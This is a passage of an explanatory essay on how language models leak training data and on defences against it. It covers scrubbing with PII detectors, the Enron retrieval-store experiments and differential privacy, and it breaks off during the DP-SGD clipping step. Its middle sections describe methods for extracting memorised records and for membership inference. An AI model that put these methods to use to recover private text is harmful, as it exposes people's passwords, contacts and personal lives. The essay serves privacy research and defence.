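# Differential privacy and the limits of scrubbing training data when any record may leak

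## How models leak training records, and what makes a threat untargeted

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Developers train it on a very large collection of documents, mostly web pages and books, though some companies also use emails or medical notes. A trained model sometimes reproduces passages from these documents word for word, including some that their writers never meant strangers to read. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) sorts the existing defences into two broad classes. Scrubbing, also called sanitisation, finds private passages and deletes or replaces them before the data is used. Differential privacy leaves the passages in place and puts a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the result of training.

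Suppose a company trains a model on its staff's mail, and that the mail includes this invented message:

> Tom, I'm away until Monday. If the server falls over, ring me on 202-555-0142. The admin login still opens with marigold-tram-61. And go easy on Dana this week. Her husband moved out in March and the custody hearing is on Thursday. She hasn't told the team.

The email is one *record*, a single unit of training or stored text. A record can also be a web page or a fixed-length run of words. The email contains a phone number, a password and an account of a colleague's divorce.

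### Where a record can stay

The training task is to predict what comes next. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model outputs a probability for every possible next token. After "Mary had a little", to use an example from Carlini (2020), in *Privacy Considerations in Large Language Models*, it gives "lamb" a high probability. The training program then checks which token really came next in the document and computes a loss, which is large when the model gave that token a low probability. For a document of tokens $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ the loss is

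$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1}).$$

The program slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, in the direction that lowers the loss. It then repeats this with more text.

The training objective doesn't distinguish general patterns of English from private details. The loss on Tom's email falls if the model gives the password "marigold" a higher probability after "The admin login still opens with". The password is arbitrary, so knowing English doesn't help predict it, and the loss on those tokens can't fall much unless the weights retain something about that email. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) point out in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* that the "optimal" solution to the training task would be to memorise the next token for every prefix in the training set.

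Training usually happens in stages. The survey *Identifying and Mitigating Privacy Risks Stemming from Language Models* (Smith, Shamsabadi et al., 2023) describes pre-training on huge amounts of barely curated text, often from the web, followed by fine-tuning on a smaller set for a particular job. Fine-tuning sets are more likely to contain text that nobody intended for the public, and the company's mail would normally be added at that stage.

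A record can also sit outside the weights, in a retrieval store, which is a searchable collection of text that the system consults when it answers. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual steps. An encoder turns every stored document into a vector, a list of numbers, and does the same to the user's question. A similarity function scores each document against the question. The model then receives the few best matches along with the question and writes its answer from both. If an employee asks what to do about a dead server, the system may well retrieve Tom's email, including the part about Dana's divorce.

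Some systems consult the store at every word. In the design that Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Implications of Retrieval-Based Language Models*, studied, each entry pairs an encoded stretch of text with the word that followed it. The system finds the entries nearest to the current text, turns their distances into a probability for each next word, and blends the result with the model's own prediction:

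$$p(y \mid x) = \lambda\, p_{\text{store}}(y \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\, p_{\text{model}}(y \mid x).$$

Say λ is 0.3, the store gives "marigold" a probability of 0.9, and the model on its own gives it one in ten thousand. The blended probability is about 0.27, so the model can output the password even though its weights never memorized it.

An operator can delete the email's entry from a store, but the weights have no such entry. In *Does GPT-2 know your phone number?*, Wallace, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) raise the legal question of whether a developer must retrain the model from scratch if someone wins a request to have their data deleted.

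### Memorisation and extraction

A model memorises a record when it retains that particular record, beyond the general patterns the record shares with others. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) measures this by whether the model gives the record an unusually high probability. Extraction is a narrower term for recovering a record's text by querying the model, and plenty of memorised text is never recovered that way. A model might give the password "marigold-tram-61" a probability a million times higher than it gives comparable strings, but that probability could still be too small for the password to appear in a lifetime of sampling. Cooper and colleagues found that for one large model, Llama 3.1 70B, probabilities as low as $10^{-27}$ could be enough to show that it had memorised a passage from a book.

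"Unusually high" needs a baseline. A capable model will repeat a sentence when asked, whether or not the sentence was in its training data, so the repetition is not evidence of memorization. Cooper and colleagues therefore compare training passages with matched passages that the model cannot have seen. On Wikipedia, OLMo 2 32B completed ten-token endings from outside its training data about 24% as often as endings from inside it. The model completed the unseen endings by guessing well, and a study without this comparison would have counted the same kind of guess on training passages as a leak.

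The number of documents that contain the text also matters. Carlini and colleagues call a string *k-eidetic memorised* if someone can extract it from the model and it appears in at most *k* training examples. Tom's email appears in only one, so it has *k* = 1. A software licence that appears on thousands of web pages has a very large *k*, and few people would mind if a model reproduced it.

A model can memorise a few records almost perfectly even if it treats nearly all the others as it treats new text. Before researchers attacked OpenAI's GPT-2, many in the field assumed that large models would hardly leak training data, because they associated memorisation with overfitting, where a model does much better on its training data than on new text. GPT-2's training loss was only about 10% below its loss on unseen text, but that figure is an average, so it doesn't rule out memorisation of individual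 records.

### Membership inference and its two error rates

Membership inference means deciding whether a given record was in the training set. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a game. A referee trains a model on a random dataset, then flips a coin to decide whether to give the attacker a record from that dataset or a fresh one from the same source. The attacker may query the model and then has to guess which kind of record it is.

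An attacker who plays this game with Tom's email already has a copy of it, so its contents are not secret from the attacker. But whether a record was in the training data can itself be a secret. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, gives the example of a medical study of patients with a rare disease, where knowing that someone's record was in the data reveals their diagnosis.

In practice the attacker computes a score, for instance from how low the model's loss on the record is, and flags the record as a member when the score passes a threshold. The *true-positive rate* is the share of members that the attack flags, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of non-members that it flags. Loosening the threshold can raise both rates but cannot lower either.

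Even a low false-positive rate can produce many false positives, because non-members usually far outnumber members. Suppose an attacker has 200,000 passages, of which 200 are memorised training text, and an attack that flags all 200. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the attack also flags about 2,000 non-members, so only about one in eleven flagged passages is training text. At 0.1%, it flags about 200 non-members, so about half of the flagged passages are training text.

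Carlini and colleagues want researchers to report the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, 0.1% or less, instead of average accuracy. They compare two imaginary attacks. Attack A identifies a known 0.1% of users perfectly and guesses at random on the rest. Attack B is right 50.05% of the time on every user. Their average accuracy is identical, but B is useless, while A seriously harms the people it identifies. Average accuracy can mislead about real attacks too. A simple loss-based attack on an image classifier had an accuracy of 60% but found no members of the training set at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

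### Canaries

A canary is an artificial secret that an auditor plants in training data to measure leakage. Carlini, Liu and colleagues introduced the term in *The Secret Sharer* (2018). They added a single sentence containing a social security number to five megabytes of financial news and trained a model too small to memorize the whole text. Given the start of the sentence and the first few digits, the model completed the number.

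A canary can register a leak long before anyone could extract it, because the auditor can rank the planted secret against every alternative. If $|R|$ is the number of possible secrets, then

$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 |R| - \log_2 (\text{rank}).$$

A four-digit code has 10,000 possible values. Exposure is about 13.3 for the code the model ranks first and 1 for a code in the middle of the ranking. In one test in *The Secret Sharer*, the model ranked the planted nine-digit number first and gave it roughly fifteen times the probability of the second-ranked number, which differed by one digit.

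Such a reading may not carry over well to real records. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) planted codes in synthetic emails similar to Tom's and fine-tuned models to rewrite the emails formally. When the draft included the code, the models learned to copy it and could barely recall it later. When the code was blanked out and the models had to produce it from the surrounding text, they could learn to recall it reliably. Codes that appeared only twice also looked more exposed when the same training run included other canaries that appeared more often. A low reading on a planted code is therefore weak evidence about the marigold password. Schwarzschild and colleagues add that a data owner may not know which records are easiest to recover, or how to find out.

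### Generate, then rank

Someone attacking a model from outside usually doesn't know what to look for, unlike an auditor using a canary. Wallace and colleagues call this the harder part of their attack on GPT-2: "we do not know a priori what kind of text to look for". The attack, which Carlini and colleagues describe in full, gets around this problem in two steps.

The attacker first has the model generate text in bulk. The researchers generated three sets of 200,000 passages, each about 200 words long, and varied the starting conditions to make the output more diverse.

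The attacker then ranks the passages by how likely each is to be memorised, which is membership inference applied to the model's own output. GPT-2's confidence alone was a poor guide. With the simplest way of generating text, only 9% of the passages selected by confidence and inspected were memorised, because the model also gives high probability to repetitive text, such as one phrase over and over. It worked much better to compare GPT-2's confidence with a second measure, taken from a smaller model or even an ordinary file-compression program. Repetitive text scores as easy on both measures, so it drops down the ranking. Text moves up if GPT-2 gives it a high probability but the compressor can hardly shrink it, and such text was probably in GPT-2's training data.

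The researchers inspected 1,800 highly ranked passages and confirmed, with OpenAI's help, that 604 were in the training data. Of the passages selected by the best combination of methods, 67% were confirmed. The 604 included 109 passages of news, 79 of log files and error reports, 54 of licences and legal notices, 46 that named private individuals, 32 with contact details and 31 of computer code. The researchers did not seek any particular passage, and an attacker using this approach learns what the model stored only after extracting it.

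Retrieval stores are vulnerable to the same approach. Tran and colleagues describe attacks that use unrelated text to retrieve whatever documents lie nearest to it, then use the leaked content to choose the next queries.

### Targeted and untargeted threats

Huang and colleagues call a privacy risk *targeted* when it concerns a specific segment of text, such as a phone number, an address or other personally identifiable information (PII). The attacker wants only that segment of the record. In an *untargeted* attack, the attacker wants the entire training example, whatever it contains.

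In their survey, Smith and colleagues instead call an attack untargeted if it recovers any memorised text, and targeted if it starts from a prefix the attacker already holds, such as the opening of a private email, and recovers the rest. Al-Kaswan, Izadi and van Deursen (2024), in *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code*, make nearly the same distinction and also call untargeted attacks "unguided".

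The two definitions usually agree, but they can classify an attack on Tom's email differently. Suppose an attacker has the first line and wants the rest. The attack is targeted under the survey's definition, because the attacker holds a prefix, but untargeted under Huang and colleagues' definition, because the attacker wants the whole message. The survey classifies attacks by what the attacker knows, which a defender can seldom find out, while Huang and colleagues classify them by whether the text at risk has a recognisable form, which a defender can act on. For defence, then, a threat is targeted if the attacker wants a recognisable kind of text that the defender can also search for, and untargeted if the attacker will take any record.

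Al-Kaswan and colleagues consider targeted attacks more serious than untargeted ones because an attacker can go after specific information, such as a person's email address. They seem right about the harm to that person, but untargeted attacks are harder to defend against.

### What a search finds in the email

Most scrubbing tools include search patterns, short formulas that describe the shape of a string. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026) describes a set of these for email addresses, IP addresses and North American phone numbers, with extra rules to avoid false alarms, such as requiring a valid area code and no further digit after the number. Tom's colleague wrote the phone number in a standard format, so a pattern of this kind finds it. Tools that rely on a trained model instead of a pattern can miss such numbers. According to *Unmasking the Reality of PII Masking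 Models* (2025), three such tools detected no private information in 33.7%, 2.8% and 77.5% of the test cases built around phone numbers.

The password is harder to catch with a pattern. *A Comparative Study of Light-weight Language Models for PII Masking* (2025) notes that patterns work well on structured information and badly on unstructured information. A pattern could look for the word "password" and take whatever follows, which would work on one real email that Huang and colleagues quote, where the writer typed "password:" first. But Tom's colleague wrote "login", and the password itself is two ordinary words and a number. A defender could add a rule for this case after reading the email, but the pattern was meant to avoid the need to read every email.

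Pattern matching can't detect the divorce, because the passage has no digits or distinctive format and uses only common words. Brown and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a woman called Alice texts two friends about her divorce and the friends go on discussing it. Deleting all of Alice's messages would still leave her secret in theirs. Dana is worse off because she neither wrote nor received the email and may not know it exists.

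After scrubbing, then, the record looks like this:

> Tom, I'm away until Monday. If the server falls over, ring me on [PHONE]. The admin login still opens with marigold-tram-61. And go easy on Dana this week. Her husband moved out in March and the custody hearing is on Thursday. She hasn't told the team.

This scrubbing works completely against an attacker who collects phone numbers. The defender knows what the attacker wants, writes one pattern to match it, runs the pattern over every record, and can then use a second detector to count what is left.

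Scrubbing the email does almost nothing to stop an attacker who will take any record. In their test for untargeted attacks, Huang and colleagues count a record as recovered when a score for its longest shared sequence of words with the attacker's text exceeds 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker who extracted the scrubbed email would easily pass this test against the original, because the two differ by a single item. Even if the defender also deleted the password and the lines about Dana, the attacker might still value knowing that the server is unattended until Monday. No list of forbidden strings covers everything an attacker might want, and a defender who deleted all of it would have no training data left. Huang and colleagues call removal "impractical" in the untargeted case for this reason.

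Researchers have drawn four conclusions about what to do. Some would still remove private data first, since a search easily removes the secrets it can recognise. Advocates of differential privacy would bound the influence of every record alike, without trying to tell private text from harmless text. Others would combine easier defences, such as deleting duplicate documents and testing for leaks before release, and accept that the combination comes with no guarantee. Brown and colleagues would train only on text that its writers explicitly produced for public use.

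## The case for removing private data first

A system cannot leak information it never held. If the company deletes the phone number from Tom's email before training, and from every other message that repeats it, no attack on the model can recover it, however many queries the attacker sends and whatever new methods researchers invent. This holds for any kind of model. Because scrubbing changes the text itself, the company can scrub the mail once, then use it to train a model and later add it to a retrieval store.

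Many organisations also have a ready-made list of what to delete. Huang and colleagues point to HIPAA, the US health privacy law, which defines 18 identifiers, including names, addresses and phone numbers.

Removing private data also takes little computing power. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026) describes a detector for twelve kinds of identifier that needs a third of a gigabyte of graphics memory and processes about 60 chat conversations a second on one card. If emails are about as long as those conversations, it could check half a million of them in under two and a half hours. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, documented in *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026), can run on a laptop. Developers already scrub very large collections, including the 154-billion-token corpus described in *The German Commons*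 (2025).

### Finding the private text

Scrubbing tools often work in stages, beginning with whatever is easiest to recognise. Jathanna (2026), in *SurrogateShield*, sets out one such sequence, for a system that cleans people's questions to a chatbot rather than training data. Search patterns run first. Some include an arithmetic check. A run of nine digits $d_0 \ldots d_8$ counts as a US bank routing number only if

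$$3(d_0+d_3+d_6) + 7(d_1+d_4+d_7) + (d_2+d_5+d_8)$$

is divisible by 10, which rules out about nine in ten random sequences. Others need a keyword nearby. The pattern for driving licences applies only when a phrase such as "license number" appears within 60 characters.

Patterns don't work well for names, because "Dana" has the same shape as any other capitalised word. The second stage therefore uses a named-entity recogniser, a model trained on labelled text to mark the names of people, places and organisations. A small classifier then confirms or rejects the matches the recogniser is less certain about and looks for names that both earlier stages missed.

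*Recall* is the share of private items that such a tool finds, and *precision* is the share of flagged items that are private. On Jathanna's test queries, the F1 score, which combines the two, was 65% for patterns alone and 97% for the full sequence. The 97% is probably a little high because Jathanna chose the recogniser's thresholds on the same queries.

OpenAI's filter uses a single classifier that reads the text once and gives every token one of 33 labels. One label marks harmless text, and the other 32 cover eight private categories, with four labels each to show whether the token begins, continues, ends or wholly makes up a private passage. The software then picks the most probable consistent sequence of labels, which makes it less likely to flag only half of a phone number. One category covers passwords and other credentials, so the filter has some chance of catching "marigold-tram-61",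 but no category covers a divorce.

### Deleting or replacing it

The most cautious option is to drop the whole record. According to *compar:IA* (2026), the French government's site for comparing chatbots excludes every conversation in which a language model detects personal data, about 5% of the total, and publishes the rest. Its maintainers considered masking only the private passages but worried about missing some, distorting the text, or leaving people identifiable anyway.

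Developers of training data more often replace the private passage and keep the rest of the record. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained on about 8.2 trillion tokens. Its developers mask identifiers in the text they collected themselves, replacing each with a placeholder that names the type of item, such as an email address, so that the rest of the document stays usable. The developers of ELMOD, a German-first model for phones, do the same with email addresses, phone numbers, bank account numbers and credit card numbers, but leave in names and street addresses. According to *From Data to Device* (2026), they chose the four types they mask because pattern matching detects them reliably.

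Replacing private data with realistic fake values preserves the meaning of a text better than replacing it with placeholders. Jathanna used an automatic measure to compare the meaning of altered queries with that of the originals. Queries with fake values scored 94.85% for similarity, and queries with placeholders scored 81.59%. The data-preparation tool in *CuratorKIT* (2026) replaces "John Smith" with the same invented name throughout a sample, then picks a new name for the next sample so that nobody can link the two.

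### The Enron experiment

In the best-known test of scrubbing as a defense against extraction, published in 2023, Huang and colleagues used around 500,000 emails by employees of the energy company Enron as private data, Wikipedia text as public data, and GPT-2 as the public model. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, so the experiment is more useful for showing where leaks come from than for estimating how much a current system would leak.

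They studied the nearest-neighbour language model, the design that consults its store at every word. A *key encoder* produces the vectors in the store, and a *query encoder* produces the vector for the current text $x$. The system fetches the $k$ stored entries nearest to that vector. Each entry, with context $c_i$ and next word $w_i$, then adds to the probability of its own word:

$$p_{\text{store}}(y \mid x) \propto \sum_{i:\, w_i = y} \exp\!\left(-\frac{d(\text{Enc}_K(c_i),\, \text{Enc}_Q(x))}{t}\right).$$

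Here $d$ is the squared distance between the two vectors and $t$ is a constant, which Huang and colleagues set to 1. A close match counts for far more than a distant one. As before, $\lambda$ is the store's weight in the blend with the language model's prediction. The same language model is also the query encoder, which matters for scrubbing.

Huang and colleagues measured usefulness by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A model with a perplexity of 16 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens, so a lower perplexity is better.

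The targeted attack prompted the system with phrases that usually come before an identifier, such as "Please advise or call me at". It generated 10,000 candidate texts and ranked them by how likely each was to be memorised. Its success was measured by how many of the real phone numbers, email addresses and web addresses appeared among the top candidates. The untargeted attack used random web text as prompts, generated 100,000 candidates and kept the top 5,000. A candidate counted as a good reconstruction if it was close enough to a real email.

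| Encoder | Store | Perplexity | Identifiers extracted | Good reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | None | 30.28 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned on Enron | None | 20.63 | 28 | 620 |
| Public | Enron | 18.41 | 35 | 591 |
| Fine-tuned on Enron | Enron | 16.12 | 54 | 656 |

The most useful system also leaked the most, revealing 54 identifiers: 25 phone numbers, 23 email addresses and 6 web addresses. Raising $\lambda$ gave the store more weight, which improved perplexity but increased leakage. Raising $k$ improved perplexity and reduced leakage, because a small group of private entries could no longer dominate the prediction.

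Huang and colleagues then scrubbed the store and tried three kinds of replacement: the marker that ends a document, a fixed dummy value such as "123-456-789", and a random public value of the same type. They also varied which encoders they had fine-tuned on scrubbed email. Each cell below gives the perplexity, then the number of identifiers extracted.

| Replacement | Both encoders scrubbed | Only query encoder scrubbed | Only key encoder scrubbed |
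|---|---|---|---|
| End-of-document marker | 16.83 / 0 | 16.24 / 0 | 16.32 / 16 |
| Fixed dummy value | 16.51 / 0 | 16.29 / 0 | 16.16 / 22 |
| Random public value | 16.38 / 0 | 16.29 / 1 | 16.20 / 23 |

Scrubbing the store and the query encoder was enough to reduce the count from 54 to zero, and perplexity rose only from 16.12 to 16.24. The query encoder matters because it also makes predictions, so it can output a real phone number retained in its weights even when the store is clean. The key encoder did not need scrubbing because it only turns stored text into vectors, and that text no longer contained the identifiers.

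### What scrubbing costs in usefulness

Removing phone numbers and web addresses hardly affected perplexity, which isn't surprising because they make up very little of an email. Pal, Bhargava and colleagues (2024), in *The Empirical Impact of Data Sanitization on Language Models*, removed much more: names, places, organisations, dates, sensitive numbers and the titles of films and other works. They fine-tuned and tested a small model, BART, on the redacted text. Its accuracy at judging whether a film review was positive stayed at 93.7%. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell from 85.9% to 83.7%. The largest drop was on questions about a passage, where the answers are often names or dates and the score fell from 74.9% to 57.7%.

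Larger models' scores fell even more when Pal and colleagues redacted the questions put to them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on school mathematics problems fell from 96.9% to 44.6%, but it was 90.1% when they redacted only names, places and organisations.

These losses are a poor measure of how much scrubbing training data harms performance, because in many of these tests the redaction had removed information the model needed to answer. Pal and colleagues left out the more relevant combination, training on redacted text and testing on ordinary text, because they foresaw no real-world use for it. But a company would use that combination if it scrubbed its mail before training and then let staff ask ordinary questions.

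False alarms are another drawback of filtering. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, tested OpenAI's filter on 32 benchmarks and found a precision of 0.32 on medical consultations, so about two in three flagged passages were not private according to the dataset's labels. Some of these apparent errors come from the labels themselves. De Bourcy and colleagues note that this dataset counts only the writer's own details as private, so a correctly flagged detail about somebody else is scored as an error.

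### How much detectors miss

The zero leak counts in the Enron experiment cover only identifiers that Huang and colleagues' search patterns had found. A phone number in a format the patterns missed would probably have stayed in the data, and the researchers wouldn't have counted it if it leaked.

Current detectors do very well on tidy text with plenty of clues. OpenAI's filter has a recall of 98% on its main benchmark. De Bourcy and colleagues also tested it on short synthetic examples with varying clues. Recall for phone numbers was 92% when a phrase such as "This is my home landline number" came before the number, 57% when the phrase came after it, and 32% when the number stood alone. For passwords and other credentials, recall was 71%, 42% and 36% in the same three cases. Recall for email addresses stayed above 96% throughout, since their format makes them easy to recognize.

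Tools also miss more private data when the writing is untidy. Zafar and Nowaczyk (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared tools on 100 well-formatted texts and 560 with typos, abbreviations, missing punctuation or mixed languages. Presidio, an open-source program from Microsoft that combines patterns with a named-entity recogniser, found every US social security number in both sets. Its recall was lower in the untidy texts for credit card numbers (70%, down from 90%), place names (46%, down from 73%) and phone numbers (76%, down from 80%).

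Presidio missed a fifth of the phone numbers in clean text, so "reliably" looks generous, though the test numbers were generated and real ones may be easier or harder to find. The result is a concern for current practice because the developers of ELMOD and the German Commons both used Presidio on their training data. A small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, found every phone number but mislabelled nearly half of the credit card numbers in the untidy texts as social security numbers. This confusion would hardly matter for scrubbing, since the number would be removed either way. It's more worrying that the model produced no usable output for 2.5% of the untidy texts.

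Some of the most sensitive information has no standard format. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors on 1,000 synthetic records in 25 languages. Its high-sensitivity group includes criminal offences, dates of birth and categories that European law specially protects, such as religion. Presidio found 7% of these items, GPT-4.1 found 74% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 77%. Presidio's standard recognisers mostly target names, places, dates and formatted numbers, which probably explains much of the gap. Presidio also found only 2% of partial mentions, such as a name cut down to an initial, while the two language models found 78% and 84%. A developer could close part of the gap by scrubbing with a large language model, but would then lose much of the low cost that makes scrubbing attractive.

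Miss rates also depend on what counts as private. Hsu and Berlin scored their detector twice on the same texts, with thresholds that allowed false alarms in at most 0.1% of ordinary conversations. It found 92% of social security numbers by their own labels and 24% by the dataset's original ones. The original labels included strings that nothing in the text identified, such as the supposed passport number in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" Hsu and Berlin have good reason to leave such strings out, because a detector that flagged all of them would raise constant false alarms, but any real numbers among them stay in the training data.

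Results on real records are more encouraging. *Harnessing Moderate-Sized Language Models for Reliable Patient Data Deidentification* reports a test on 3,000 emergency-department notes. The best model left a name in only four notes, and one of those names was a patient's. Its recall across every kind of identifier, counted by note, was 93%. *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification* reports that the best of nine tools did nearly as well on 3,650 records from a UK hospital group as the clinicians who had marked up the same records.

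Adapting a detector to the text it will filter helps a lot. De Bourcy and colleagues raised their filter's recall on a set of legal and medical questions from 80% to 96% by training it further on a tenth of the available examples. Uppala found that about 500 labelled examples were enough for an older, smaller model to overtake the untuned filter on one general benchmark, though medical text took about 1,000. So a company that labels some of its own mail can probably do much better than the off-the-shelf figures suggest. Checking the result by hand is realistic for a hospital but not for a web-scale collection. The audit in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) covered 0.1% of a web-scraped dataset, partly because people had to inspect what the tools flagged.

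A missed identifier doesn't always leak. The Enron emails contained 3,775 distinct identifiers that the patterns could find, and the attack on the leakiest system recovered 54 of them, or 1.4%. If a detector had missed one identifier in ten, and the missed ones had leaked at the same rate, the attacker would have recovered about five. Going from 54 to five would be a large gain for a company worried about phone numbers, and it would take a few hours of computing.

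### When the attacker will take any email

None of this applies to the untargeted attack. Huang and colleagues don't report an untargeted attack on their scrubbed systems, but there is little reason to expect scrubbing to have changed the result. Their patterns found phone numbers in 1,921 emails, web addresses in 1,641 and email addresses in 1,013. Even if no email contained more than one of these types, that makes 4,575 emails, under 1% of a collection of 500,000. Scrubbing would have left the rest unchanged. Removing identifiers also doesn't make a text anonymous. In *A False Sense of Privacy*, Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) inferred sensitive facts about people from scrubbed records.

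Moving the private text from the weights to the store didn't reliably help either. Huang and colleagues conclude that a private store is riskier than private fine-tuning. In their Enron tests, the private store leaked more identifiers than the fine-tuned model (35 against 28) but fewer whole emails (591 against 620). On medical transcriptions, the public encoder with a private store gave 122 good reconstructions, against 769 for the fine-tuned model alone, and the version with the store also had better perplexity.

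Huang and colleagues had no way to list what to remove, so they tried diluting the private data with public text instead. They replaced the Enron store with a public one and fine-tuned some encoders on all the private emails plus public text equal to 5% of the private set. The first two rows below have no store and are for comparison.

| Store | Key encoder | Query encoder | Perplexity | Good reconstructions |
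|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | Private | 20.63 | 620 |
| None | – | Public | 30.28 | 0 |
| Public | Private | Private | 21.46 | 561 |
| Public | Mixed | Mixed | 21.10 | 601 |
| Public | Private | Mixed | 21.12 | 545 |
| Public | Mixed | Private | 21.43 | 498 |
| Public | Private | Public | 31.57 | 54 |

The best of the usable mixtures gave 498 good reconstructions, 24% fewer than the 656 from the fully private system. (The paper's conclusion reports a perplexity of 21.12 alongside this reduction, but its results table gives 21.43.) This mixture lost most of the benefit of private data. Compared with fine-tuning the model and using no store, it cut reconstructions by a fifth and had slightly worse perplexity.

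The system in the last row allowed 92% fewer reconstructions than the fully private one, but its perplexity of 31.57 was worse than that of the untouched public model, which leaked nothing. That is more than the slight loss of usefulness Huang and colleagues describe. Putting 50,000 private emails back into the public store improved perplexity to 19.16 but raised the number of reconstructions to 617, about the same as for the fine-tuned model without a store. Huang and colleagues call these methods preliminary and the improvements modest.

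### Looking for secrets without a list

In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini and colleagues had already tried to find secrets without specifying what a secret looks like. They split the training data into two non-overlapping parts, trained a model on each, and compared the two models' perplexity on each sentence, a measure of how poorly a model predicts it. The perplexities should be similar for an ordinary sentence, since both models have learned ordinary English. A sentence with a unique secret appears in only one part, so the model trained on that part should have much lower perplexity on it. They removed every sentence for which the two perplexities differed substantially.

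The idea is attractive because it tests for memorisation directly, so in principle it could catch Dana's divorce as easily as a phone number. In practice it missed some secrets. It can miss a secret that is repeated in the data. If Tom's colleague sent the password in two emails and one landed in each part, both models would learn it and there would be no disagreement to detect. Carlini and colleagues don't explain the other misses. A likely cause is that two models trained on different text disagree a little about almost everything, so a weakly memorised secret doesn't stand out.

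"The Secret Sharer" recommends scrubbing "at every opportunity", and a developer can scrub first and then train with differential privacy. But the paper does not class scrubbing as an effective defence against memorisation, because typos and unknown formats mean that no list of forbidden text is ever complete.

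## The case for differential privacy

Differential privacy (DP) limits how much any single record can change the trained model, whatever the record contains. A developer who trains with it therefore never has to decide whether a passage is a phone number, a password or an account of a divorce. NIST's December 2023 draft guidelines on DP explain that the definition treats all information as identifying, so nobody has to work out which details could identify someone. The final version is *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025).

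This suits an untargeted threat because the limit applies to each of the company's 500,000 emails, and the company can't know which of them an attacker will end up with.

Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced differential privacy in 2006 for statistics drawn from databases, and the US Census Bureau used it to publish the 2020 census. The same idea applies to language models. A model that never saw Tom's email can reveal the password in it only by a lucky guess. If training with the email produces nearly the same distribution of models as training without it, an attacker's chance of getting the password is nearly the same too.

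### The definition

Let $D$ be the company's mail and $D'$ the same mail without the email to Tom. Datasets that differ by one record in this way are *neighbours*. Let $M$ be the training procedure, including all its random choices, and let $S$ be any set of models that training might produce, such as all the models that complete "The admin login still opens with" correctly. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

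$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

for every pair of neighbours and every set $S$. The inequality must also hold with $D$ and $D'$ exchanged.

Epsilon (ε) limits the factor by which one record can change a probability. The factor is 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1, 7.4 at ε = 2 and nearly 3,000 at ε = 8. Suppose one training run in a million would produce a model that completes the password even without the email. At ε = 2, adding the email can raise that to about seven in a million.

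Delta (δ) is a small allowance added to the ε bound. When it is zero, the guarantee is *pure* ε-DP. NIST's draft illustrates the danger of a large δ with a program that picks one record at random and publishes it in full. If the dataset holds 500,000 emails, each has a two-in-a-million chance of exposure, so the program satisfies the definition with δ = 0.000002 even though it always publishes somebody's email. A sensible δ is therefore far smaller than one divided by the number of records. Versions of DP built on Gaussian noise rule out this kind of total failure, and for them δ is mostly a convention for stating the result.

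DP is a property of the procedure and not of the data, as Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal (2025), in *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning*, point out. Their survey also restates the definition as a limit on membership inference. Whatever test an attacker uses,

$$\text{true-positive rate} \le e^{\varepsilon} \times \text{false-positive rate} + \delta.$$

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, ε = 2 keeps the true-positive rate below about 0.74%. At ε = 8 that limit rises to nearly 100%, so it guarantees almost no protection.

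### Attacks, repeated use and groups of records

The same limit applies to anything people do with the trained model, whether an attacker samples 200,000 passages and ranks them or uses a method nobody has invented yet. Researchers call this property *post-processing*. It holds because, for any attack, the models on which it succeeds form a set $S$, and the definition covers every such set. The limit applies even to an attacker who has every email except Tom's, an assumption that would defeat most other defences. It requires that the attacker sees the private data only through the model.

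When a company uses the same mail twice, the values of ε add up, and so do those of δ. This is called *composition*. If the company trains a fresh model on the mail every month at ε = 1, the total after a year could be 12. NIST also warns in its draft that DP in one release does not protect another release that lacks it. If the company trains a model with DP and then loads the mail into an ordinary retrieval store, DP protects only the model's weights.

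*Group privacy* extends the guarantee from one record to several. To get from the full mail to the mail without any of three copies of an email, remove one copy at a time. Each removal can change a probability by a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, so all three together can change it by $e^{3\varepsilon}$. For $k$ records the guarantee becomes

$$\left(k\varepsilon,\ \delta\,\frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}\right).$$

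### One step of private training

The usual way to train with DP is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). It follows the ordinary training loop but limits what each record can contribute and adds noise to mask that contribution. One training step on the company's mail might go as follows.

The program draws a random batch, including each email independently with probability $q$. At $q$ = 1/500, an average batch has 1,000 emails.

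For each email $i$ in the batch, the program computes a gradient $g_i$, a list of numbers specifying how to change each weight to lower the loss on that email. Ordinary training needs only the average of these gradients, but DP-SGD needs each one separately because an unusual email can produce a very large gradient and dominate the average.

The program then *clips* every gradient to a maximum length $C$:

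$$\bar g_i = g_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\right).$$

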